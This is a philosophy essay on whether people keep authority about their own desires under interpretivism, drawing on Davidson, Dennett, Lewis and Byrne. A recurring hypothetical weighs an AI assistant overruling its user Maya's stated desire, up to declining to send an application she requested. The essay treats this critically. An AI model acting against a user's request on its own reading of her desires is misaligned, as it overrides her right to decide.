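# First-Person Authority about Desire under Interpretivism

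## What are first-person authority and interpretivism?

First-person authority is the presumption that people are right when they sincerely say what they currently believe, want or intend. Interpretivism is the theory that what a person believes and wants is whatever an ideal interpreter, an imagined and fully informed observer, would attribute to them. If such an observer's verdict captures everything there is to know about what a woman wants, it is not obvious why her own word should count for more than a neighbour's. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the American philosophers most closely associated with interpretivism, each tried to explain what authority the speaker still has. The question also matters in practice, since an AI system may hold far more evidence about a person's conduct than any neighbour does.

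### Desires and reports of desires

A desire is a state of mind with typical effects on action, feeling and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will usually make herself a cup, and until she does she will feel an urge to, find the idea pleasant and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. According to the most widely held theory, only action matters, and to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or a kind of learning. The choice of theory matters whenever someone's feelings conflict with her actions.

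Desires, like beliefs, hopes and intentions, are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, such as that it will rain. Belief and desire differ in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world and is false if it does not, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. People can also have an attitude for months while seldom thinking about it, as when a man wants to propose to his partner. Desires also vary in strength, so eating ice cream does not show that someone never wanted to lose weight. He may have wanted the ice cream more.

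A self-ascription is a person's present-tense statement or judgement that they have a certain attitude. Suppose Maya, a lawyer, tells a friend that she wants to leave her firm and teach. The friend will normally believe her and ask which subject she wants to teach, but will hardly ever ask how she knows that she wants this. If a colleague of Maya's had said the same thing about her, the friend might have believed it too, but would have stopped believing it as soon as Maya denied it. This willingness to take Maya's word over her colleague's is the everyday form of first-person authority.

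### What authority is not

A person can have first-person authority and still be wrong about her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, whose therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, so she attributes to herself a distrust she doesn't have and overlooks the trust she does have. Few, if any, philosophers today think people are immune to such errors about all their mental states. A presumption that people are right about their own minds is compatible with these errors, because evidence can defeat it.

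Authority also differs from privileged access, the idea that people know their own minds especially securely, or by a method open to nobody else. Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, separates all of these. Introspection could be open only to the person herself and still be unreliable. People might also find out about their own minds much as they find out about other people's, but do it somewhat better. Security and method concern a person's beliefs about herself, whereas authority concerns what she says and how her hearers may treat it. Privileged access may turn out to explain authority, but it isn't part of the definition.

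The word "authority" can also mean a right to decide. In Doyle's illustration, a father is an authority on his son's biography because he knows the facts, on the length of the boy's hair because he is the one cutting it, and on the boy's bedtime because he has the right to set it. Maya has something like this last kind of authority over whether she resigns. She would keep it even if she had no idea what she wanted and everyone around her knew. People confuse this right with authority about their desires when they answer "you don't really want this" with "it's my life". The reply may be true, and it may be a good reason for the other person to stand aside, but it doesn't address the claim about what they want.

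### The dispute over specifying authority

Some philosophers doubt that anything definite remains once these related notions are set aside. Barz (2018), in *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, asks for a specification of first-person authority that meets three requirements: many self-ascriptions must have the feature, statements about other people's minds must lack it, and it must be puzzling in a way that calls for philosophy and not only psychology.

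He then considers candidates, one of which is that a hearer cannot rationally doubt a sincere self-ascription by someone who understands her own words. But friends often recognize one another's self-deceptions, and even sensations supply counterexamples. In an old thought experiment, tormentors tell a victim that they are about to brand her with a red-hot poker, then press an ice cube to her stomach instead. She shouts that she is in pain, and they have good reason to doubt it. Restricting the claim to reports of merely having a thought in mind would save it, but would exclude nearly everything people say about themselves, including what they say about their desires.

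A weaker candidate is that a hearer may believe a self-ascription without supporting evidence, so long as there is no evidence against it. Barz objects that self-ascriptions are no different from other testimony in this respect. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station seems entitled to believe the answer. If such trust is acceptable without evidence, it is equally acceptable when a stranger reports that a colleague is in pain. If testimony always needs support, self-ascriptions need it too, and the presumption in their favor disappears. Barz's remaining candidate is that people are less willing to question self-ascriptions. That may be true, but explaining it is a matter for psychologists. He concludes that specifications of authority are either interesting but false, or true but of minor interest.

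Doyle answers by looking at what it takes to overturn a self-ascription. Suppose he tells a friend that Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost. If she knows that Tom doesn't care about baseball, she can reject the report even if she can't explain Doyle's mistake. Now suppose he tells her that he wants a cup of coffee, and she knows that he doesn't drink coffee. According to Doyle, she should still take him at his word unless she also has grounds for some explanation of how he went wrong, such as that he is trying to fit in, drunk, confused or deceiving himself. She need not voice the explanation, and it need not be true, but her evidence must entitle her to it.

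Winokur (2022), in *There Is Something to the Authority Thesis*, also answered Barz, arguing that several specifications of the thesis are both plausible and puzzling. Neither Doyle's reply nor Winokur's persuaded Barz. In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Barz (2023) argues against Doyle using the case of Ralph, a professor who plainly treats women as less intelligent than men but says he believes the sexes are equal. The evidence doesn't favour either of two explanations, that he is lying to keep his colleagues' good opinion or that he is deceiving himself to keep his good opinion of himself. Barz argues that if Doyle requires evidence for one particular explanation of Ralph's error before his colleagues can disbelieve him, they have to believe him, which is absurd. If Doyle requires only evidence that some explanation exists, the requirement adds nothing, since every error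 has a cause and evidence of the error is already evidence of that.

There seems to be room for a reading of Doyle's demand between these two. Ralph's colleagues have a short list of explanations, each with something in its favour, which is much more than a conviction that he must have gone wrong somehow. On this reading, the demand is neither absurd nor empty. It is less clear whether it applies only to self-ascriptions, because one would want a similar explanation before dismissing an honest witness who had stood two feet from the accident. But a hearer can decide whether to believe Maya without answering that question. The hearer does have to decide whether evidence against Maya's statement is enough, or whether some idea of how Maya came to misreport her own desire is also needed.

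### Interpretivism stated

The usual formulation of interpretivism comes from a critic. In 1998 the philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, found in Dennett and Davidson the conjecture that there is no gap between the best judgement of someone's beliefs and desires and the truth about them. Dennett had written that really believing something is a matter of what figures as a belief in the most predictive interpretation of the believer. Davidson had written that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn". Byrne put the common idea as a biconditional about belief, which he took interpretivists to regard as a priori, knowable by reflection alone. Rewritten for desire it runs:

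> *x* wants that *p* if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to *x* the desire that *p*.

The formula's value depends on what "suitably informed" means. If the interpreter started with a list of Maya's desires, the formula would be true but uninformative, since anyone could read the desires off the list. Stipulating that the interpreter never errs about desires would be just as empty. The interpreter has to work out Maya's desires from scratch, which Davidson calls radical interpretation. Maya's own words are part of the evidence. The interpreter hears Maya say that she wants to teach, but has no guarantee at the start that the statement is true.

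Byrne explains why interpretivism need not be a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that to want something is just to behave, or tend to behave, in certain ways. Interpretivists can let the interpreter consider facts unrelated to behaviour, though Dennett and Davidson think she has no need to look inside the head. For example, she could take into account that someone is a hollow shell controlled remotely from Mars, which might count against his having any desires, however convincing his behaviour. Interpretivists also consider her judgement indispensable, because they think no table matches each desire to a pattern of movements. A behaviourist with such a table could read off what people want without an interpreter. The difference shows in the case of a woman who stutters. The crudest action-based theory of desire implies that she wants to stutter, because she is disposed to, but an interpreter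 trying to make sense of her life would hardly say so.

The biconditional does not reduce the mental to something else either, since the interpreter's attributions are themselves beliefs. It still ties desires to the physical world. The interpreter would attribute the same desires to two physically identical people in identical surroundings, so people cannot differ in their desires without a physical difference in them or their surroundings. The biconditional also does not make desires relative to the observer, because anyone who disagrees with the ideal interpreter is mistaken, whether that is Maya's friend, her employer or Maya herself.

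Byrne rejects the view, but mentions another version on which the ideal interpreter is the subject herself, made perfectly introspective. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, drops the ideal interpreter altogether. For Curry, to have an attitude is to fit well enough some actual interpreter's model of a person with that attitude. His example is George, who poses as an ethical vegetarian to impress his boss, Nadia. She has a sound idea of what an ethical vegetarian is like, but wrongly thinks that George fits it. Both versions make it harder to say that an outsider with more data is closer to the ideal, because the first makes the ideal interpreter a perfectly introspective Maya and Curry's has no ideal interpreter.

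### The overruling argument

The third-personal form of the biconditional, which Byrne found in Davidson and Dennett, allows that anyone who interprets Maya better than she interprets herself might know better than she does what she wants. Suppose she uses an AI assistant with access to ten years of her messages, calendar and spending. It attributes to her a desire for security stronger than her desire to teach, and predicts that she will refuse every teaching post. An argument in the assistant's favour goes as follows.

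1. What a person wants is what a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to them.
2. The AI comes closer to that interpreter than the person does.
3. So, where the AI and the person differ about what the person wants, the AI's attribution should prevail.

The first premise is the biconditional. The second is an empirical claim, and it is less certain than the size of the archive suggests. Maya has forgotten most of what is in those messages, but she has had ten years of thoughts that she never typed. An ideal interpreter would also want to know what she does when she isn't using her phone.

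Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion needs further support, because a source that is better overall can be wrong on the point in dispute. There is also reason to doubt that hearers defer to self-ascriptions because they take the speaker to be the best-placed expert. In *Expressing First-Person Authority*, Parrott argues that two equally good mechanics deserve equal deference about an engine, but a devoted therapist who knows a person's attitudes as well as she does still does not get equal deference about them. He also notes that a mechanic becomes more credible as he cites more evidence, whereas a man becomes less credible if he says he must believe his colleagues are plotting against him, and cites as evidence that his therapist calls him paranoid and that he keeps watching them furtively. Parrott offers these contrasts as motivation, not proof. One could object that no outsider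 equals the subject's expertise, but he answers that psychological research often finds that close friends and family do about as well. If he is right, the assistant could know Maya's desires as well as she does, or better, and still lack her authority about them.

She and the assistant may also differ less than they appear to. She said that she wants to teach, and the assistant found that she wants security more. Both can be true, as with the dieter and the ice cream. Even if she turns down every school that writes to her, her statement may have been accurate. They disagree only if she meant that on balance she wants to teach, or if the assistant denies that she wants to teach at all.

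"Prevail" is ambiguous, because the assistant could overrule Maya in three ways. It could disbelieve her and go on treating her as someone who will stay at the firm, whatever she says. It could contradict her by telling her that she does not really want to teach. Or it could act against her report, for instance by not sending an application she has asked it to submit. One can do any of these without the others. A doctor may disbelieve a patient without saying so, and a man who hides his brother's cigarettes has no doubt that his brother wants one. The three also need different justifications. Disbelief has to be justified by evidence, including, if Doyle is right, evidence of how Maya went wrong. Contradicting a person requires considering the effect on her, because she may come to accept a false account of herself, as Kate did from her therapist. Acting against the report conflicts with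 Maya's right to decide, and an interpreter does not acquire that right by being correct about what she wants.

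## How does an interpreter work out what someone wants?

People act on beliefs and desires together, so an act that fits one desire will fit almost any other if an observer changes the beliefs to match. Suppose Maya leaves her office early and walks into a secondary school. The obvious explanation is that she wants to find out whether she would like to teach there. But she would have done the same if she had wanted to vote and believed that the school was a polling station, or if she had wanted to avoid a client and believed that he would never look for her there. She might even have wanted to stop thinking about teaching and believed that an hour among teenagers would put her off the idea.

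### One choice, two unknowns

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two mountains. He wants a view into the next valley. The easier mountain may offer one, while the harder mountain certainly does. He would most like to make the easy climb and get the view, and would least like to make the easy climb and see nothing. He values the hard climb somewhere between these two outcomes. If he values it exactly halfway between them, he will choose the easier mountain whenever he thinks it probably has the view.

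Now suppose he sets off up the harder one. He may doubt that the easier one has a view. Or he may be 80 per cent sure that it does, but mind the extra effort so little that he would rather not risk missing the view. An interpreter who already knew how much he valued each outcome could infer something about his beliefs from this choice, and one who already knew his beliefs could infer something about his values. But an interpreter who doesn't yet know his beliefs or his values can't infer either from the choice.

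In the 1920s the British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that many choices together can reveal both what someone wants and what she believes. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and an experimenter offers her two gambles on a coin: tea for heads and coffee for tails, or the other way round. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The experimenter can then use even-chance gambles to measure how much more she wants one thing than another, and use those measurements to work out how confident she is of anything else.

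The method works only if her preferences form a rational pattern. If she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, nobody can say how much she wants any of them. Davidson thinks people mostly meet this condition because an interpreter can attribute desires to someone only as parts of a roughly rational pattern. The less rational the pattern, on his view, the less definite the attributions can be.

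### Preferences between sentences

Ramsey's experimenter has to describe the gambles, and so assumes that his words mean the same to the woman as they do to him. A radical interpreter can't assume this, so he has to work out what her words mean as well as what she believes and wants. He can't work out her language first and her beliefs afterwards, because which sentences she accepts depends on both. If she accepts a certain sentence whenever a whale surfaces, it may mean that there is a whale, or it may mean that there is a fish, if she believes that whales are fish.

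Davidson's unified theory, which he first published in 1980, solves for belief, desire and meaning together. Its basic evidence is which of two sentences a person would prefer to be true. An interpreter could discover this, Davidson thinks, without knowing what either sentence means. To get from such preferences to beliefs and desires, he borrows a version of decision theory from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. "Desirability" in Jeffrey's theory is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that a sentence is true. To learn that it will either snow tomorrow or not snow is to learn nothing, so that sentence has a desirability of zero. But its desirability must also be the average of the desirabilities of snow and no snow, weighted by how probable the person thinks each is. So for any sentence *s*:

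> prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not-*s*) × des(not-*s*) = 0

Davidson would be about equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. Learning that there will be a war would appal him, but he would hardly mind learning that he won't find a quarter. If each piece of good news has a value of 1, the war −1,000 and the missing quarter −0.001, the equation implies that he gives peace a probability of about 99.9 per cent and the quarter about 0.1 per cent. Even without numbers, the interpreter can tell that if two sentences would be equally good news, the person has more confidence in the one whose falsity would be worse news.

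Desirability in this sense differs somewhat from desire in the ordinary sense. Davidson accepts that he places almost no value on surviving the next few minutes, because he is practically certain that he will. If Maya already had a teaching post and was sure of keeping it, "Maya teaches" would have a desirability close to zero for her, although her friends would still say that she wants to teach.

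To use the equation, the interpreter has to recognize the word for "not" in a language he doesn't yet understand. Davidson shows that he can work this out from the speaker's preferences too. A sentence and its negation can't both be better news than a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. The interpreter can find the expression for "not both" by looking for a way of joining sentences that always follows this rule and a few related ones, and "not both" is enough to define "not", "and" and "or".

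The interpreter then looks at what makes the speaker more or less confident that a sentence is true. If she gives a sentence a high probability in a downpour and a lower one when she can barely see the rain, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If believing a second sentence makes her more confident of the first, the second may mean that there is a patter on the roof. Once the interpreter knows what enough of her sentences mean, he can say what she wants, since he already knew which sentences she wanted to be true. Davidson wants to show that someone could in principle work out beliefs, desires and meanings without taking any of them for granted. He doesn't suggest that anyone learns a language this way.

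Davidson's interpreter starts with a person's attitudes to plain sentences such as "Poverty is eradicated", which she may believe or want to be true. Davidson deliberately leaves sentences about what would be good or desirable for later, and none of the basic evidence consists of reports of desires. In Maya's case, the interpreter starts with her attitude to "I teach", and her statement "I want to teach" is another sentence he has to interpret.

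Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, ask how an interpreter can tell whether a woman picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she believes it is. Davidson answers that if the interpreter uses the wrong test, the results won't make sense. This answer has some merit, because tautologies are the most probable sentences, so an interpreter who had mistaken belief for preference would find them at the top of every ranking. In a ranking by desirability, they belong somewhere in the middle.

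Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise the more serious objection that a woman's preferences may meet all of Jeffrey's conditions without settling whether she thinks snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen, so more than one interpretation may fit them. The decision theories that would single out one interpretation either require more consistency than ordinary people have or rely on information that a radical interpreter couldn't get. Davidson knew that Jeffrey's method leaves some indeterminacy and thought this appropriate. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the woman may have a definite opinion about the snow, in which case the interpreter has missed it.

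### What charity adds

The interpreter also needs a way to exclude absurd interpretations that fit the evidence, such as that Maya enters the school because she wants to buy a horse and believes that schools sell them. Davidson excludes these by the principle of charity, which he later preferred to call a policy of rational accommodation. The interpreter must find the subject largely rational, largely right about the world, and desirous of many of the things he would want himself. If a cold wind makes both of them button their coats, he should conclude that she wants to be warm, as he does.

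Davidson thinks that interpreters have no choice but to be generous, because they can identify an odd desire only against a background of desires that they understand. An interpreter can say that Maya is foolish to want to give up her salary only if he has already found that she values money, leisure and the good opinion of her friends roughly as other people do. Otherwise, he would have no reason to attribute that desire to her rather than some other.

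Jackman (2003) recounts in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* that Neil Wilson introduced the principle of charity as a rule about names, on which a name refers to whichever individual makes the most of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine, Davidson's main influence, turned it into advice for translators, who should suspect a bad translation before they suspect the speaker of silliness. Davidson asked interpreters to find people both right and rational, and Jackman objects that these are different requirements. The difference matters a good deal for desires, because a desire can't be true or false. An interpreter can't make Maya right about the world by attributing one desire to her instead of another. He has to ask whether the desire gives her a reason for what she does, and whether its object is the sort of thing that people want.

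An interpreter can be charitable without believing everything Maya says. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig suggests treating charity as a constraint on the whole interpretation, under which most of the general beliefs it attributes to her, and most of the beliefs about her surroundings, must be true. An interpretation could easily meet that constraint and still imply that she is mistaken in thinking she wants to teach. If people have first-person authority about their desires, something besides charity must support it.

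### Lewis's six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter far more information. He imagined a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact and no mental ones. The task is to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean. Lewis proposed six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy, at least for the most part.

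| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his history |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to speak truly in his language, and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
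| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis's version of charity allows Karl's desires to differ from ours, as long as some set of basic values would lead to our desires when combined with our beliefs and to Karl's desires when combined with his. If Karl wants to drink from a polluted well, he may value his health as much as we do but not know about the pollution. The basic values only have to match approximately, since Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

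The Manifestation Principle matters most to first-person authority, because it connects a person's attitudes with what he would say. Unless Karl has a reason to be deceptive or secretive, the interpreter should be able to read his beliefs off the sentences he could be brought to say. Lewis thought there should be a companion principle for desires, but admitted that he didn't quite see how to state it.

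Assertions are less direct evidence of what someone wants than of what they believe. A man who believes that it is raining can show this by saying "It's raining", but a man who wants rain has to say something like "I want it to rain", which is direct evidence only of his *belief* that he wants rain. An interpreter who infers the desire from this sentence is assuming that people are normally right about what they want, which is what a defender of first-person authority has to explain. Requests avoid this problem, since "Pass the salt" doesn't describe the speaker's state of mind. But people request only things that they think someone might give them, and they want many other things too.

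Lewis and Davidson also disagreed about the role of speech in interpretation. Lewis complained that Davidson's method in the early 1970s relied too much on what people say and too little on the rest of what they do. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour, including speech, and only then settle what Karl's words mean. Davidson later chose to start from preferences, which partly answers the complaint, although he still means preferences between sentences. On Lewis's approach, the interpreter first treats Maya's saying "I want to teach" as just a movement of her mouth and throat, to be explained along with her walk through the school gates.

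### Predicting from what a person ought to want

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method that he thinks everyone already uses, which he calls the intentional strategy or intentional stance. To predict what something will do, we first treat it as a rational agent. We work out what beliefs, and then what desires, it ought to have given its situation and purpose. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would best further its goals if its beliefs were true.

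Dennett adds more detailed rules for the two middle steps. We should assume that a person believes all the truths that her experience has made available and that bear on her interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trustworthy friend having been misinformed. We begin with the most basic desires, including those for survival, food, comfort, entertainment and freedom from pain. Then we add desires for whatever she thinks is good for her, and for whatever she thinks is the best means to other things she wants. A bizarre or harmful desire also needs a special explanation.

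An interpreter following these rules would attribute to Maya a desire for a secure income almost at once, since nearly everyone has one. The interpreter would be slower to attribute a desire to take a large pay cut, and might never think of it without knowing something else about her. Evidence from speech makes a great difference. Dennett remarks that nobody could attribute to a man a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless the man had said so. He also warns that speech can make a desire sound more specific than it was. If a man asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many, the man has to name a number he had never thought about.

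### What each interpreter may look at

These interpreters work from different evidence, which affects which desires they can find. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour and its circumstances. Davidson often credits the interpreter with knowing which sentences the speaker accepts, but Ludwig takes this to be an intermediate stage, which the interpreter must reach from behaviour alone. On Ludwig's reading, the interpreter can't even take the fact that they are both human as a reason to assume that the speaker's mind resembles her own.

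Dennett's interpreter is more like an ordinary person without the usual limitations. Byrne, who calls her the Homely Interpreter, pictures her at home with film of the subject from every angle. She interprets by the same unspoken rules as everyone else, but never misapplies them, loses concentration or gets the non-mental facts wrong. She has to see the subject, whereas Davidson's interpreter could in principle work in a laboratory from a written record. Byrne compares the Homely Interpreter to someone judging whether a painting is beautiful, who couldn't do so from a list of the coloured patches on the canvas.

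Lewis's interpreter knows everything physical about Karl, including what happens in his brain and how he would have behaved in other circumstances. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why this matters for reading attitudes from inner mechanisms. He proposes that researchers try to build "thought logging" systems, which would record an AI's goals, judgements and other attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgement that a certain queen move would achieve it. The project suits Lewis's interpreter, who could use the program's internal states to compile the log, but not Davidson's, who is restricted to behaviour.

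An interpreter who can inspect the mechanism still has to interpret it. As Chalmers points out, a researcher may find that the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system without knowing whether it represents killing humans or not killing them. Even when the researcher has identified the whole proposition, the system might have it as a goal, believe it, or merely be supposing it. Similarly, a brain state that represented Maya in front of a class might belong to a wish, a fear or a memory. To tell which, an interpreter would have to find out what the state does, for example whether it leads her to fill in application forms or throw them away.

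Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a "real-life task", since nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers thinks that interpreting an AI system is closer to a real-life task, because researchers can know almost everything about its computations, though they still lack a complete theory of how to work out its attitudes from them. A researcher who studied Maya's AI assistant might therefore have the kind of evidence that Lewis's interpreter has. The assistant has only messages, appointments and payments from which to interpret Maya, which is less than Davidson or Dennett would give it.

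### Can an ideal interpreter miss a desire?

Byrne formulates interpretivism as the claim that a person has exactly the attitudes an ideal interpreter would attribute to them. This is false if the interpreter could miss even one attitude, and Byrne gives three reasons to think the interpreter could. He writes about beliefs, but his objections also apply to desires.

In the most fanciful cases, the subject misleads or eludes the interpreter. A man might give off rays that confuse anyone who comes near enough to interpret him. We can't always avoid the problem by asking what the interpreter would have concluded without the rays, because the man's beliefs might cause them. Another subject might be too small to see. A third might have such sharp senses that he would notice any observer, and so believe, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter turned up, he would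 lose the belief she had come to discover. A desire could disappear in the same way if, for example, a man wanted to sing only while he was sure that nobody could hear him.

Following a suggestion by Crispin Wright, interpretivists might reply that the formula should cover only what people want while an interpreter is present. Byrne answers that this leaves out everyone who is alone and doesn't help with the rays, which would still confuse an interpreter who was present. These cases aren't a problem for Davidson's interpreter if she can work from a record in her laboratory. Byrne is attacking the view that the formula is true a priori, and a merely possible exception refutes that view, even if these cases seem too strange to count against Dennett.

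His second objection uses an ordinary case. A man walking alone through a forest sees a motionless rabbit in the grass and thinks "a rabbit". He doesn't slow down or turn his head, and he forgets it before the end of the walk. He certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit, because if he had met a hunter just afterwards, he would have mentioned it. But he moved exactly as he would have if he had never noticed the rabbit, so an interpreter who knew only his actual movements couldn't tell that he had the belief.

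Suppose that Maya passes a piano shop on her way to the station and feels a brief desire to go in and play. Her phone rings, she walks on at the same pace, and by the end of the call she has forgotten the piano. If the owner had been at the door and invited her in, she would have accepted. Neither a film of her walk nor a question that evening would reveal the desire. It is much more plausible to deny that there is a fact of the matter about Maya's brief desire than about the desire of a man who has carefully hidden his love for his brother's wife for twenty years. People have more reason to hide their desires than their beliefs about rabbits, so the objection may be even stronger for desire than for belief.

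Looking inside Maya's head might help, but an interpretivist can't guarantee in advance that it would. If the desire to play the piano were just a certain brain state, a scientist could detect it without an interpreter. The best reply is to let the interpreter know what Maya would have done in other circumstances, including if the shop's owner had spoken to her. Byrne objects that these facts mustn't include what she would have *wanted*, and that it is hard to say which other facts to include. He adds that no ordinary observer or anthropologist has this sort of knowledge, so an interpreter who has it is no longer an idealized version of either, as Dennett's and Davidson's interpreters are supposed to be.

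It seems an interpretivist could accept this and give the interpreter more evidence. Lewis's evidence already included facts about what Karl would do in other circumstances. Byrne doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis was asking how physical facts determine mental ones and used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize the question. Still, someone who wanted to keep a close tie between desire and interpretation could borrow Lewis's evidence. The drawback is that the ideal interpreter would then know how Maya would act, and what she would say, in countless situations that never arise.

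Byrne's remaining objection is that Dennett's interpreter has to understand what her subjects say, but there is no guarantee that she can learn their languages by everyday methods. Building in a knowledge of those languages would give her facts about her subjects' minds at the outset. Davidson argues that language is essentially public, so an observer must be able to discover what a speaker means. Byrne replies that this shows at most that other people can understand any language. It doesn't follow that someone could learn a language by watching one particular speaker, who may hardly ever talk.

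Ludwig, writing about his work with Ernie Lepore, proposes the weaker principle that, for any given speaker, *some* speaker in *some* environment could interpret them correctly. This respects the public character of language and allows for Byrne's quiet speaker. But Ludwig thinks it is too weak to support most of the conclusions Davidson wanted, which require that any speaker could interpret any other in any environment.

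Since all three objections mainly concern attitudes that the interpreter fails to find, an interpretivist could also keep only half of the formula and claim that if the interpreter would attribute a desire to someone, the person has it. Byrne considers this version for belief and objects that a man may see a cup on a table, say that it is there and reach for it, while suspecting that it is an illusion and hiding his suspicion from the trickster. Likewise, Maya may apply for a teaching post, prepare for the interview and talk about it happily only to frighten her partners into giving her a raise. To rule this out, the interpreter must again know what Maya would do in other circumstances, for example if her partners gave her the raise before the interview.

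Suppose, though, that the interpreter does know this, and that the weaker claim is true. If she attributed to Maya a desire for security, Maya would have that desire, but Maya might also have a desire to teach that the interpreter didn't find. An AI that relied on this version of interpretivism could add to Maya's account of what she wants, but it couldn't conclude that she was wrong merely because it had found no sign of the desire she reported. Byrne mentions an even weaker version, on which the interpreter is right only about whether someone has a mind at all. He thinks this version would be very hard to refute, but it has no bearing on what Maya wants.

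### Predicting without interpreting

Maya's assistant predicts that she will refuse every teaching post. It could be right each time without having interpreted her. Dennett discusses an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human movements particle by particle, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. In Dennett's version, a human overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone, asking her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate every turn and near-collision of the drive to do so.

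Dennett thinks the Martian has missed something real. Mr Gardner could have taken another road or gone to another shop, and he would still have come home with wine. To see what these possible journeys have in common, one has to see that he wants to bring wine home. A system that predicts Maya's replies from statistical patterns in her messages might likewise miss what her refusals have in common. It might also describe her in terms of desires, as the assistant does when it says she wants security more than she wants to teach. But its success in predicting refusals doesn't show that this description is correct, because she would refuse just as reliably if she wanted to teach more than anything else but was convinced she would be bad at it.

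An ideal interpreter who knew what Maya would do in other circumstances could tell these explanations apart. The interpreter would know whether Maya would accept a teaching post that paid as much as the law firm, and whether she would accept one at the usual salary if an experienced teacher had watched her teach a class and praised her. The assistant's ten years of records may contain no evidence on either point. More records of the same life wouldn't necessarily help, since Maya may never have had a well-paid offer or a trial lesson. The assistant could ask her what she would do, but then it would have to decide how far to believe her answer.

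## Why does Davidson presume that speakers know what they want?

If Maya's assistant asks her whether she wants to teach and she says yes, the assistant has to decide how far to trust her answer. Davidson thought that a hearer should begin by presuming that such an answer is true. In "First Person Authority" (1984), the opening essay of *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he tries to explain why, and why hearers don't presume the same when a colleague says what Maya wants.

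Speakers have more authority about some attitudes than about others. Davidson gives the example of a man who intends to lock a door by turning a key. He wants the door locked and believes that turning the key will lock it, and this desire and belief cause him to want to turn the key. He speaks with special authority about the desire and the belief, but less directly about what caused what. Similarly, Maya could have authority about whether she wants to teach without having much about why. If the assistant told her that she wants to teach because her father was a teacher, it would not be challenging her statement that she wants to teach.

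### Explanations that explain too little

One traditional explanation is that Maya knows her desires by introspection. Davidson objects that this doesn't explain why people should see better when they inspect their own minds than when they inspect anyone else's. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought there was no deep difference to explain. He held that people find out about themselves as they find out about others, but are usually better placed to do it, just as a wife finds her husband's conversation less surprising than she did when they were engaged. Davidson replies that people seldom use evidence to find out what they themselves believe or want.

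The British philosopher A. J. Ayer compared the speaker to an eyewitness, whose word we prefer to second-hand reports. But an eyewitness loses credibility if he turns out to be short-sighted or prejudiced. According to Davidson, people never lose their special claim to be right about their own attitudes, even when someone has shown that they were wrong.

Many philosophers since Wittgenstein have observed that we attribute desires to other people on the basis of what they do, and to ourselves on no basis. Davidson agrees, but he can't see why this should make self-ascriptions more trustworthy, since claims made without evidence aren't usually better than claims made with it. He thinks the difference also creates a new problem, because "want" might mean one thing when Maya says she wants to teach and something else when her colleague says she does. P. F. Strawson had argued that anyone who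 understands such a word must accept that it applies in both ways. Davidson answers that this describes how people use the word without showing that it has a single meaning.

Deferring to speakers might also be a mere convention. Richard Rorty imagined people who at first described their own minds by watching their own behaviour. They then found that they could do so without watching, and that these new self-ascriptions explained their behaviour better, so they agreed to treat them as privileged. Davidson replies that a sceptic could still doubt whether the two kinds of ascription concern the same states. Sydney Shoemaker attached the presumption to a class of utterances instead of a kind of knowledge. He couldn't say why those utterances should be privileged, but his approach led Davidson to ask what a speaker and a hearer each know about a particular utterance.

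### "Wagner died happy"

Suppose that Davidson sincerely says "Wagner died happy". His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Davidson and his hearer both know that he holds this sentence true.
2. They both know that he knows what it means.
3. Anyone who knows that he holds the sentence true, and knows what he means by it, knows what he believes.
4. So Davidson knows what he believes, but his hearer may not.

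The hearer can know that Davidson understands his sentence without understanding it herself, as a tourist can know that a waiter understands the menu. Davidson attributes the same knowledge to himself and the hearer in the first two steps, so he hasn't assumed the difference between them that he is trying to explain. But he still has to show why we should presume that speakers, and not their hearers, know what the speakers' words mean.

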